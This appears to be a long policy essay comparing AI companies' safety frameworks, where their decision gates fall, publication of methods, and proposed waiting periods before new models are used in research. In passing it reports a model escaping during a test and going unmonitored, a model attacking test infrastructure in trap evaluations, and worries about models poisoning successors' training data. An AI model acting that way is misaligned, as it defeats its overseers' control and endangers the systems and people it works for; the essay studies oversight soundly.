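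Cotra also argues that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and reports, because legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately. Researchers at these companies already read such documents to see how others train and monitor their models, but Cotra finds that the documents usually lack the detail needed to copy a technique. If one company keeps a good monitor secret, every other company could be left with a worse one.

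Delaney and Acharya worry that the public and its representatives don't know enough about AI companies' internal models. They expect the gap between internal and public systems to widen, because a company with a model that speeds up research has a strong reason not to share it with competitors. They want the US government to require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. Companies could report this confidentially to a regulator without revealing their methods to rivals.

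The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that make every model more capable. Disclosing software flaws works well because the maker can usually fix them within weeks and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals had already deceived a company by imitating a chief executive's voice by phone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

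The framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science. An appendix suggests that it could also cover careless users, which brings it closer to the present dispute. Other AI companies are the most likely to apply a faster training method, and the fear is that they will build powerful models before anyone can control them. No published defence cancels out the help a published method gives them. But keeping such a method secret is also very profitable, so a company's statement that it did so for safety deserves some scepticism.

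Sorting methods into safe and dangerous ones is difficult because some are both. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a way of training models from human feedback, partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes. It later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Evidence about risk can also be both helpful and dangerous. AP's (2026) report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled was an important warning, but rivals could also learn from it that automating research is worthwhile.

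In that case publication was clearly right. Rivals were already automating their own research, so the headline can't have taught them much, while the public had no other way to learn it. Companies should generally publish safety techniques and evidence of danger, and hold back detailed methods that mainly make models more capable. Redactions could also expire. If a method is likely to be common knowledge after a year, the company could agree at the outset to release the evidence then, so that outsiders could at least check the evaluator's judgement.

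### When rediscovery makes the decision matter little

Publishing or leaking a method becomes practically irreversible once a team outside the company's control understands it and can use it. If the police seize stolen files before anyone has studied them, for example, most of the details may stay secret. Seizing files cannot contain a general idea, because people can pass it on in one conversation.

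How much a disclosure matters depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway. Imagine that each competitor has a 5% chance of discovering it in any month. With only one competitor, the method stays secret for 20 months on average. With ten working independently, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the average wait falls to about two and a half months. If whoever finds it then publishes, the first company's secrecy will have delayed the method's spread by only about that long.

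If the ten competitors all keep their discoveries secret, though, each one still needs 20 months on average. Publishing then saves most of them more than a year. As AI companies become more secretive, each remaining publication therefore matters more. The argument that competitors would soon have found a method anyway was stronger in 2017, when most leading laboratories published their work, than it is now.

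Faster research shortens the time competitors need to rediscover a method, without making that head start less important. If AI doubles the speed of everyone's research, a competitor that needed 12 months needs only six. But the company that has the method makes as much progress in those six months as it once made in a year.

Disclosing a method matters little when several capable teams are close to finding it, as they were with reasoning models in late 2024, but a great deal when the insight is unusual, cheap to apply and likely to stay useful for years. A company often cannot tell which situation it is in, because it does not know what its rivals have found. If the method mainly increases capability, it is then safer to err on the side of waiting, since the company can still publish later. Waiting to publish a safety method, however, has a lasting downside, because other companies will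 train and use models without it in the meantime.

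## Where the labs' safety frameworks place their decision gates

The four leading safety frameworks have their most thorough decision gates at public release. They also have gates for internal use in some circumstances, and for training only once a model is extremely capable. None has a gate for publishing research methods, which companies decide on case by case.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which risks its *Preparedness Framework* tracks most closely, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has almost the same criterion. Both companies apply it to the final catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, but not to the development steps that lead there. A company can therefore take irreversible harm very seriously and still have no gate before an irreversible development step.

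### Four frameworks and five steps

The comparison covers four documents:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, from 15 April 2025
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, from September 2025
- Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, which replaced its earlier Frontier AI Framework

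In the table, "before" means the company reviews evidence or waits before it takes the step. "After" means a requirement starts only once tests have revealed a dangerous ability, by which time the company has usually taken the step. Some entries describe company practices that go beyond the written framework.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing capable weights | None; general security measures and goals | After: security rises at High | After: recommended security rises with ability | After: access tightens at High |
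| Training and testing | None; risk reports describe the dangers | Before further work, at Critical | None | Before further work, at Critical |
| Broad staff access | Before, by company practice | Before, at High for hacking; by November 2026, a review for other models too | Before, at the thresholds for AI research | Before, if staff use counts as deployment |
| Use in building successors | Before, through a separate 14-day wait | None below Critical | Before, if it involves large-scale internal use | None of its own |
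| Publication of methods | None | None | None | None |

Nearly every requirement to act before a given step applies only once the company concludes that a model has reached, or probably has reached, a capability threshold. Until then, staff may carry on. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's November review are exceptions, because they don't depend on a particular test result.

Storing weights is hard to guard in this way because testers need a saved model before they can find out that it is dangerous. The weights are therefore always in storage before anyone learns that they need better security. A company can secure them in time only by forecasting the danger. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it can formally assess a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. That provision is sensible, but OpenAI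 decides when the forecast justifies using it.

The rules for successor models mostly address capability rather than inherited faults. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Meta presumes that a slightly modified model belongs in the same risk category as the original. Both rules avoid a lot of repeated testing, but a student model can inherit a fault from its teacher without becoming more capable, and neither rule would then trigger a new assessment.

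This matters more as models take over training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model. The Preparedness Framework has no separate gate for letting a model supervise training.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a qualitatively new one. The framework covers only disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

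OpenAI's main gate comes before deployment at the High level and during development at the Critical level, although it has to protect the weights during development at both. At Critical, for all three kinds of ability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation to top management on two internal reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, which OpenAI can supplement with experiments by experts or outside evaluators. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide its abilities. The Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, and how well that protection works.

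The process depends on having enough capable people to do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The rules at High cover internal use only in part. Of the three abilities, only hacking has a rule at that level requiring safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects to this narrow scope and to the lack of any stated level of assurance for safeguards. Under a broader provision, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model can carry out long tasks without direction and is at High in any category. However, the framework lists this among "potential responses" to abilities that OpenAI cannot yet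 measure well.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, High for hacking. That rating required secure weights during development and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but the intrusion happened during a test, before the second requirement applied. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company left the escaped model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. This is a general weakness of rules based on capability, because a company that underestimates a model also gives it weaker safeguards.

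The thresholds for self-improvement are far apart. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That triggers only stronger security. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it:

- It has an agent that outperforms human research scientists.
- It makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months.

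OpenAI would meet its speed threshold very late. If "several months" means three, it would first have made as much progress as 15 months at its 2024 pace would produce. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of its fastest earlier pace, is much easier to reach. OpenAI's other sign, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but staff would probably have put slightly weaker agents to work on developing successors long before then.

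### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. By then it was already training Astra and using it internally.

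Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as required by the framework. The slowdown was milder than the wording, though, because OpenAI allowed any work that met its stricter security requirements to continue. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still preparing the update on 18 August.

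OpenAI's actions can reasonably be defended. The requirements it announced on 7 August could count as the missing Critical standard, and work in a well-isolated environment is much less dangerous than in an ordinary one. Stopping everything might also have interrupted necessary safety testing. However, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within a few weeks, while it had a valuable model almost ready to sell. Outsiders had no previously published standard to compare its decisions with.

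On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had been holding back. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as OpenAI's first release at the Critical level.

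The evidence that Astra could exploit software flaws was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found a way to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

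The evidence for the safeguards was good but more open to interpretation. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used traps based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it.

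Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests. Other protections, including filters, monitoring, and limits on who can use its most advanced hacking abilities, may stop these requests. But the framework gives no maximum failure rate, so a reader cannot tell whether 8.5% was well within the acceptable range or barely inside it. The same wording would have allowed OpenAI to approve the release with a failure rate of 15%.

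OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its framework since the summer. In August, it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and planned to extend the framework to match. Its November account of its safeguards covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn, with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. If OpenAI's proposed safety cases become mandatory, they would add a gate during frontier training, which the High level lacks.

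OpenAI (2026) also published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released. One of its better rules requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification.

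OpenAI designates this document as its official framework under California's SB 53, which can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published rules. The gates for earlier stages are mostly in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI probably has more legal freedom to depart from them.

### Google DeepMind's gate before wide internal use

Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Staff must analyse in detail how they have reduced the risks to a manageable level, and a company governance body decides whether the argument is adequate.

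Of the four companies' written rules, this is the most direct attempt to put a gate before broad staff access. It also covers some use in building successors, since researchers would mainly want such a model for that purpose.

The phrase "large-scale" has no numerical definition. A pilot with 200 researchers might not count as large-scale, yet those researchers could direct thousands of agents and make considerable progress on the next model. The company could close this gap by measuring scale by the agents' computing power and permissions as well as the number of human users.

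The trigger may also come late. One of the research levels concerns AI progress becoming substantially faster than its historical rate, which a company normally discovers after its staff have used the model, or several models, for some time. The other level concerns a model that can fully automate the work of a Google research team at a comparable cost. Evaluators can test for this more easily in advance by giving the model tasks that a team has already completed.

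Google DeepMind links its recommended security to the same levels, with defences at around RAND's SL3 for accelerated research and SL4 for automated research. Its documentation for Gemini 2.5 described defences in line with SL2. No company could improve its security that much in the few weeks between a surprising test result and a planned rollout, so it would have to start long before the model reached the threshold.

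In its framework, Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field and warns that one developer's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. That warning applies less to the gate before internal use, because a model that sabotages Google's own systems would harm Google whatever its rivals did.

### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry

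In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety standards for the next level of capability. METR compared three early company policies and found that all of them included conditions for halting development and deployment.

Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February, with the stated aims of keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, the opening section contains the recommendations to the industry, and the rest covers Anthropic's own roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and governance.

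This split makes the policy more honest about what one company is willing to do alone, but it also weakens the gates. The recommendations tie dangerous abilities to demanding safeguards, but Anthropic does not promise to stop if it is the only company without those safeguards. An appendix on competitors explains how some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what other companies do.

Unlike a gate, which depends on a condition, a roadmap goal has a target date. In February, for example, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to automate the search for weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The automated method had to match the combined findings of all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished on 6 October.

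Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company archives goals once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them. Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks in this way while it continued to develop the models that such networks would protect. If it had failed to complete the study, it would not have had to stop any other work.

The risk reports are stronger because they cover unreleased models such as Model 2 and outside experts review parts of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use, a distinction the other three companies' frameworks do not include. It also describes a review process before internal deployment, which Anthropic first tried in a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

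A report can influence the company's next decision, but it mostly describes risks the company has already taken. Company leaders, including a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, decide how to respond to the findings, and outside reviewers have no veto.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy by 19 November, as its stock market listing approached. The report linked the decision to Anthropic's AI advances. If the activated part was the threshold for automated research, then by METR's dating Anthropic had been benefiting from faster research for about a year before it applied the rule.

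### Meta's qualifications and xAI's numbers

Meta's framework resembles OpenAI's in structure. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and must then reduce the risk before deployment. It rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it would make a catastrophe uniquely possible and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta continues developing a Critical model only after completing its risk assessments and testing its safeguards.

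Meta is unusually frank in saying that the security needed after a Critical finding would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model and tight security would keep most of them away from it. This is a good argument for a real pause. But the framework requires protection of a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The High level has no such qualification, so the rule allows more exceptions for the more dangerous model.

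At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make most of the decisions. They assign the risk level based on tests of the model without safety measures. One passage of Meta's framework allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to the model's abilities, which is practical but makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the company has left one out.

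It is also unclear how the High gate applies to staff. Meta lists internal deployment as a kind of deployment it plans for, which suggests that staff access should wait until safeguards are ready. But its detailed reports accompany closed and open releases, while for internal use it promises to assess the risks regularly and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". Meta could make the gate clear by adding a sentence that defines internal use as deployment.

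xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 had the opposite problem. It gave precise numbers for deployment but said little about earlier stages. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check such criteria easily. But a model that lied in 49% of these tests would pass, so a precise threshold is not necessarily a demanding one.

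### A late finding on an illustrative timeline

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint with a dangerous ability on day 0, but nobody knows about the ability yet. Most staff get the model on day 30. Release follows 42 days later, the same interval as for Mythos Preview:

| Day | What the company does | If tests reveal the ability on day 20 | If tests reveal it on day 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stores the checkpoint | Gate is 20 days late | Gate is 55 days late |
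| 1 | Continues training and testing with tools | 19 days late | 54 days late |
| 30 | Gives the model to most staff | 10 days to spare | 25 days late |
| 40 | Has agents use it to build a successor | 20 days to spare | 15 days late |
| 72 | Releases the model | 52 days to spare | 17 days to spare |

If the company finds the ability on day 55, a gate before release can still delay the launch, and the public might take the delay as proof that the framework worked. But by then staff have used the model for 25 days. Under the earlier code-review assumptions, withdrawing the model would require about five working days of review from every engineer, and its successor might already have been trained on its output.

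Astra followed the later version of this pattern. OpenAI recognised the possible Critical ability 27 days before release, which left time to improve the safeguards for customers but was too late to protect the development work OpenAI had already done.

Companies can reduce the delay by setting an alarm below the real threshold. Google DeepMind uses this approach in its early-warning tests, which should signal when a model could reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If a model's score rises by g points a day, the company tests it every T days, and it needs d days to analyse the results and decide, the safety margin has to be:

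margin = g × (T + d)

If the threshold is 80 points and the score rises by one point a day, a company that tests every 20 days and takes 10 days to decide needs a margin of 30 points. The alarm should therefore go off at 50. A model that scores just under 50 on one test will be just under 80 when the company acts on the next result.

If AI doubles the pace of progress, the margin grows to 60 points and the alarm has to go off at 20, where many harmless models would trigger it. Testing every five days and deciding within another five would cut the margin to 20 points. A company whose research is speeding up therefore has to test more often to keep its gates in the same place. Even this may not be enough if a new training method suddenly makes a model much more capable.

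### Independent scores and company answers

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and respond to risks, and who is responsible.

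The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a lot by copying one another. But nearly half of the available points were for practices that no company had fully adopted.

Stelling and colleagues found that almost every framework lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specific model abilities that would make the company pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. For irreversible steps, the missing pause thresholds are the most serious of these weaknesses. METR's finding about early policies is compatible with this, since a company can promise to halt if its safeguards are inadequate without naming a measurable ability that would trigger the halt.

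These scores are based on what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the scoring. Under the same criteria, it might gain points for transparency because of its risk reports, but it could lose some because its commitment to pause is now weaker.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked about conduct more directly in its *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), with a question about whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One company answered "after". Another answered "partial", meaning that before this deployment outsiders had tested for hacking, scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

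The company that answered "after" may still have run its own tests before giving the model to staff, but outside evaluators could not have influenced its decision to give staff access. The "partial" answer is more encouraging because the company reports that tests for scheming and hacking come before wide access, when the results can still prevent harm inside the company. Both answers date from July 2025 and are the companies' own accounts.

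### The companies' case for flexible gates

Companies have good reasons not to make every gate automatic, because tests measure dangerous abilities imperfectly. A model that fails a test may later succeed with better tools or instructions, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also do well on a test without being able to carry out a real attack. An automatic rule could therefore stop work on a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

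Judgement can improve such a rule if companies treat doubt as a reason for caution. OpenAI did this when it tightened Astra's security more than three weeks before confirming that the model had reached Critical. The other three companies could do the same without agreeing on exactly where the threshold lies.

Frameworks also need regular revision. Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023 and that the company no longer considers it suitable for its newest systems. Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, and by the time of its August risk report it had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

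A company can misuse this freedom by rewriting a gate just before a model reaches it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the main test of OpenAI's next framework is whether it turns August's emergency safeguards into permanent requirements. A simple protection against convenient revisions would be to apply any weaker rule only to models whose training has not yet begun.

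The most common argument for flexibility is competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's view that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposes that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, but leaves the exact thresholds open. Dario Amodei raises similar concerns in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

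OpenAI's framework turns this argument into an exception. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It first has to confirm the facts rigorously, and it then has to meet three conditions:

1. The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
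3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, because only the stricter one may relax its rules. But it still allows every careful company to drop to just above the level of the least careful one. Suppose three companies' safeguards rated 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. If all three had this exception, the two stricter companies could in principle drop to 4. The condition about overall risk should stop them well before that, if they apply it honestly.

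The exception makes most sense for public release, because withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm if customers can already get it elsewhere. It makes much less sense for internal use, because a rival's poor security doesn't make OpenAI's own agents safer. OpenAI would also find it hard to confirm what a rival was doing with an unreleased model.

How much harm a pause does depends on how long it lasts. If a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless rival and stops for six months, the rival leads for the last three, and the pause may have made the world more dangerous. If it stops for two weeks, it is still ahead by two and a half months. Competition is therefore a serious argument against a long halt to training by one company alone, but a poor excuse for skipping a few days' review before giving a new model to thousands of staff.

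## Waiting periods before a new model is used for research

A waiting period is a fixed interval between the end of a model's training and its first use for a particular purpose. It applies whether or not tests have found anything, so it gives some protection if the company has underestimated the model's abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced what Anthropic would do on its own and proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry.

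### Anthropic's measures and the proposed law

Anthropic has committed not to use any new model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company calls this an experiment.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its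 progress by January, it will extend the delay.

Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a small improvement might not trigger it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

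| Measure | What it blocks | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research with the new model to make later ones more capable | The same research with older models; testing, safety research and other work with the new one |
| Delayed pretraining | Starting the next pretraining run before January | Research on better methods, and work with existing models |
| Pause in general releases | Giving the public new frontier models | Internal use, including research once the 14 days are over |
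| Proposed 60 to 90 days | The same research as the 14-day wait, at every company the law covers | The same work as under the 14-day wait |

Only the pretraining delay also postpones the risk of theft.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times links the difference to investor pressure to release new models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei replied that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström was almost speechless at how short the wait is. In his hypothetical, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

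The commitment is still unusual, since it delays some of Anthropic's research and applies even without a bad test result. Its main weakness is that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities. If staff use a new model to speed up the code for a safety experiment, the same code may also speed up the next training run.

### Registering checkpoints with an auditor

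Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had published a more detailed design on 11 November. It works as follows:

1. A legislature sets a minimum wait of X calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor the *hash* of each one it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
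3. For the next X days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. If the tests reveal no serious problem, the developer can then give the checkpoint to staff for other work.

Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can later check whether staff are using the checkpoint the developer registered. Registration gives the auditor only the hash, so it creates no extra copy of the weights for a thief to steal.

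Wang's rule applies to a model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt, so that the rule doesn't cover harmless ones. Because the comparison is with the last model to complete its wait, a developer can't avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. Ten successive improvements of 3% compound to 34%, and the rule counts the total even though no single step looks substantial. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty, which Wang leaves for others to set.

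In an emergency, the auditor can let staff use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when the developer finishes a corrected one that could counter it. The standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time.

Training can continue throughout the wait. Wang considered blocking it, but that would give developers a reason to register as few checkpoints as possible, so testers would see less of the model as it developed. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause and could apply them all at once when it ended.

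Wang's rule blocks much more than Anthropic's. Under the code-review assumptions used earlier, if a company had to withdraw a model after two weeks of ordinary staff use, every engineer would have almost three working days of review to do. Under Wang's rule they would have nothing to review, because no one would have relied on code the model wrote. However, the company would learn less from ordinary work before it had to decide.

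### Allowing only released models in research

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and would require at least 90 days of public use before a company may use a model to help build its successor.

Patel, a podcaster, argues that a company can't reasonably call a model too dangerous for customers and then trust it to build the next one. If the company's monitors might miss the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they might also miss it poisoning a successor's training data. He accepts that companies need time to prepare safeguards before a release. The public version could refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait.

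The two approaches differ most for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't intend to release. Under Wang's rule, researchers could use it after X days and the public might never hear of it, while under Patel's they could never use it to build a successor. Patel's rule would also make millions of users into testers, and they would quickly produce the huge number of outputs needed to catch rare misbehaviour.

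But public use is an incomplete test. Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's case convincing but doubts that a trouble-free release is strong evidence that a model is safe for research. That doubt seems justified, because customers don't give the model access to Anthropic's training code, so it has no chance to sabotage it, and the version they use may have filters that the internal one lacks. A release can also cause harm that nobody can reverse. For example, withdrawing a model doesn't take back useful weapons advice it has already given a criminal.

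The strongest reason for Patel's rule is the gap between internal and public models. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on AECI, the index METR used to measure the company's pace. Patel expects the gap to widen because preparing a model for customers takes a lot of work that doesn't help research. In a passage that Yedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked investment letter's estimate that Anthropic now accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

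Pausing public releases widens the gap further. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns against such pauses unless the company also slows development and internal use. It argues that a dangerous model's goals depend on the earlier model that built it, so if that earlier model was faulty, a check just before the successor's release comes too late. The essay acknowledges that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term.

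Anthropic's measures come fairly close to the pattern the essay warns about, since the public gets no new frontier models while researchers can use them after two weeks. The pretraining delay offsets this only a little, and a longer wait would do more. Suppose a company releases each model 42 days after finishing it. With a 14-day wait, the company can use the model for research for 28 days before the public gets it. With a 60-day wait, the public has the model for 18 days before the research begins. A long wait could therefore achieve part of what Patel wants without forcing a company to release a model it considers dangerous.

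### When waiting is worth its cost

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the similar choice of whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left alone. The owner can wait and still develop the area if it turns out to have little value, but cannot undo the development after learning that the area was valuable. Arrow and Fisher showed that even an owner who is indifferent to risk should count losing the option to preserve the area as a disadvantage of developing it now.

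Waiting is valuable in their analysis because the owner expects to learn something. The same reasoning gives a simple test for a new model. The numbers here are only an illustration:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, say 0.02.
- q is the chance that testing during the wait finds the flaw, say 0.5.
- r is the recoverable share of the harm if the company finds the flaw only after going ahead.
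- L is the loss if nobody responds to the flaw, say 1,000 units.

Waiting pays when

p × q × (1 − r) × L > cost of delay

With these numbers, the left side is 10 × (1 − r). If the delay causes a loss of 7 units, waiting is worthwhile only when r is below 0.3. The wait prevents just 1 unit of harm if the company could repair the mistake almost entirely (r = 0.9), but 9 units if it could hardly repair it (r = 0.1).

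The same approach can suggest how long to wait. Suppose that q is 1 − e^(−t/20) after t days of testing, or about 50% after 14 days and 95% after 60. Each day of delay loses half a unit, so 14 days lose 7. The best time to stop waiting is when another day of testing would prevent less than half a unit of harm. If none of the harm is recoverable, that happens after about 14 days, or after about 60 if the possible loss is ten times as large. People who agree about how well testing works can therefore disagree about whether two weeks is enough because they expect disasters of different sizes.

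Nobody knows how often developers find a serious flaw in a nearly finished model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release over misbehavior & safety concerns* (Schoon, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had dropped a model it had planned to release within weeks. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that finding such a flaw is not a remote possibility.

A company may also reach a different answer from the public. If Anthropic would bear only a tenth of the loss, the 14-day wait would spare it at most 1 unit of loss and still set it back 7. This is a good argument for putting the wait in law, because a company that waits voluntarily bears the whole burden and gets a small part of the benefit.

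ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that the government should be the one to wait. In comments to the White House science office, it recommends relying on existing laws and gathering evidence before imposing regulatory costs that may be irreversible. This is a reasonable objection to a large new licensing system, which would be hard to dismantle. It is less persuasive against a waiting period, because a legislature can shorten one or let it expire. If the waiting period turned out to be a mistake, some weeks of research would be lost.

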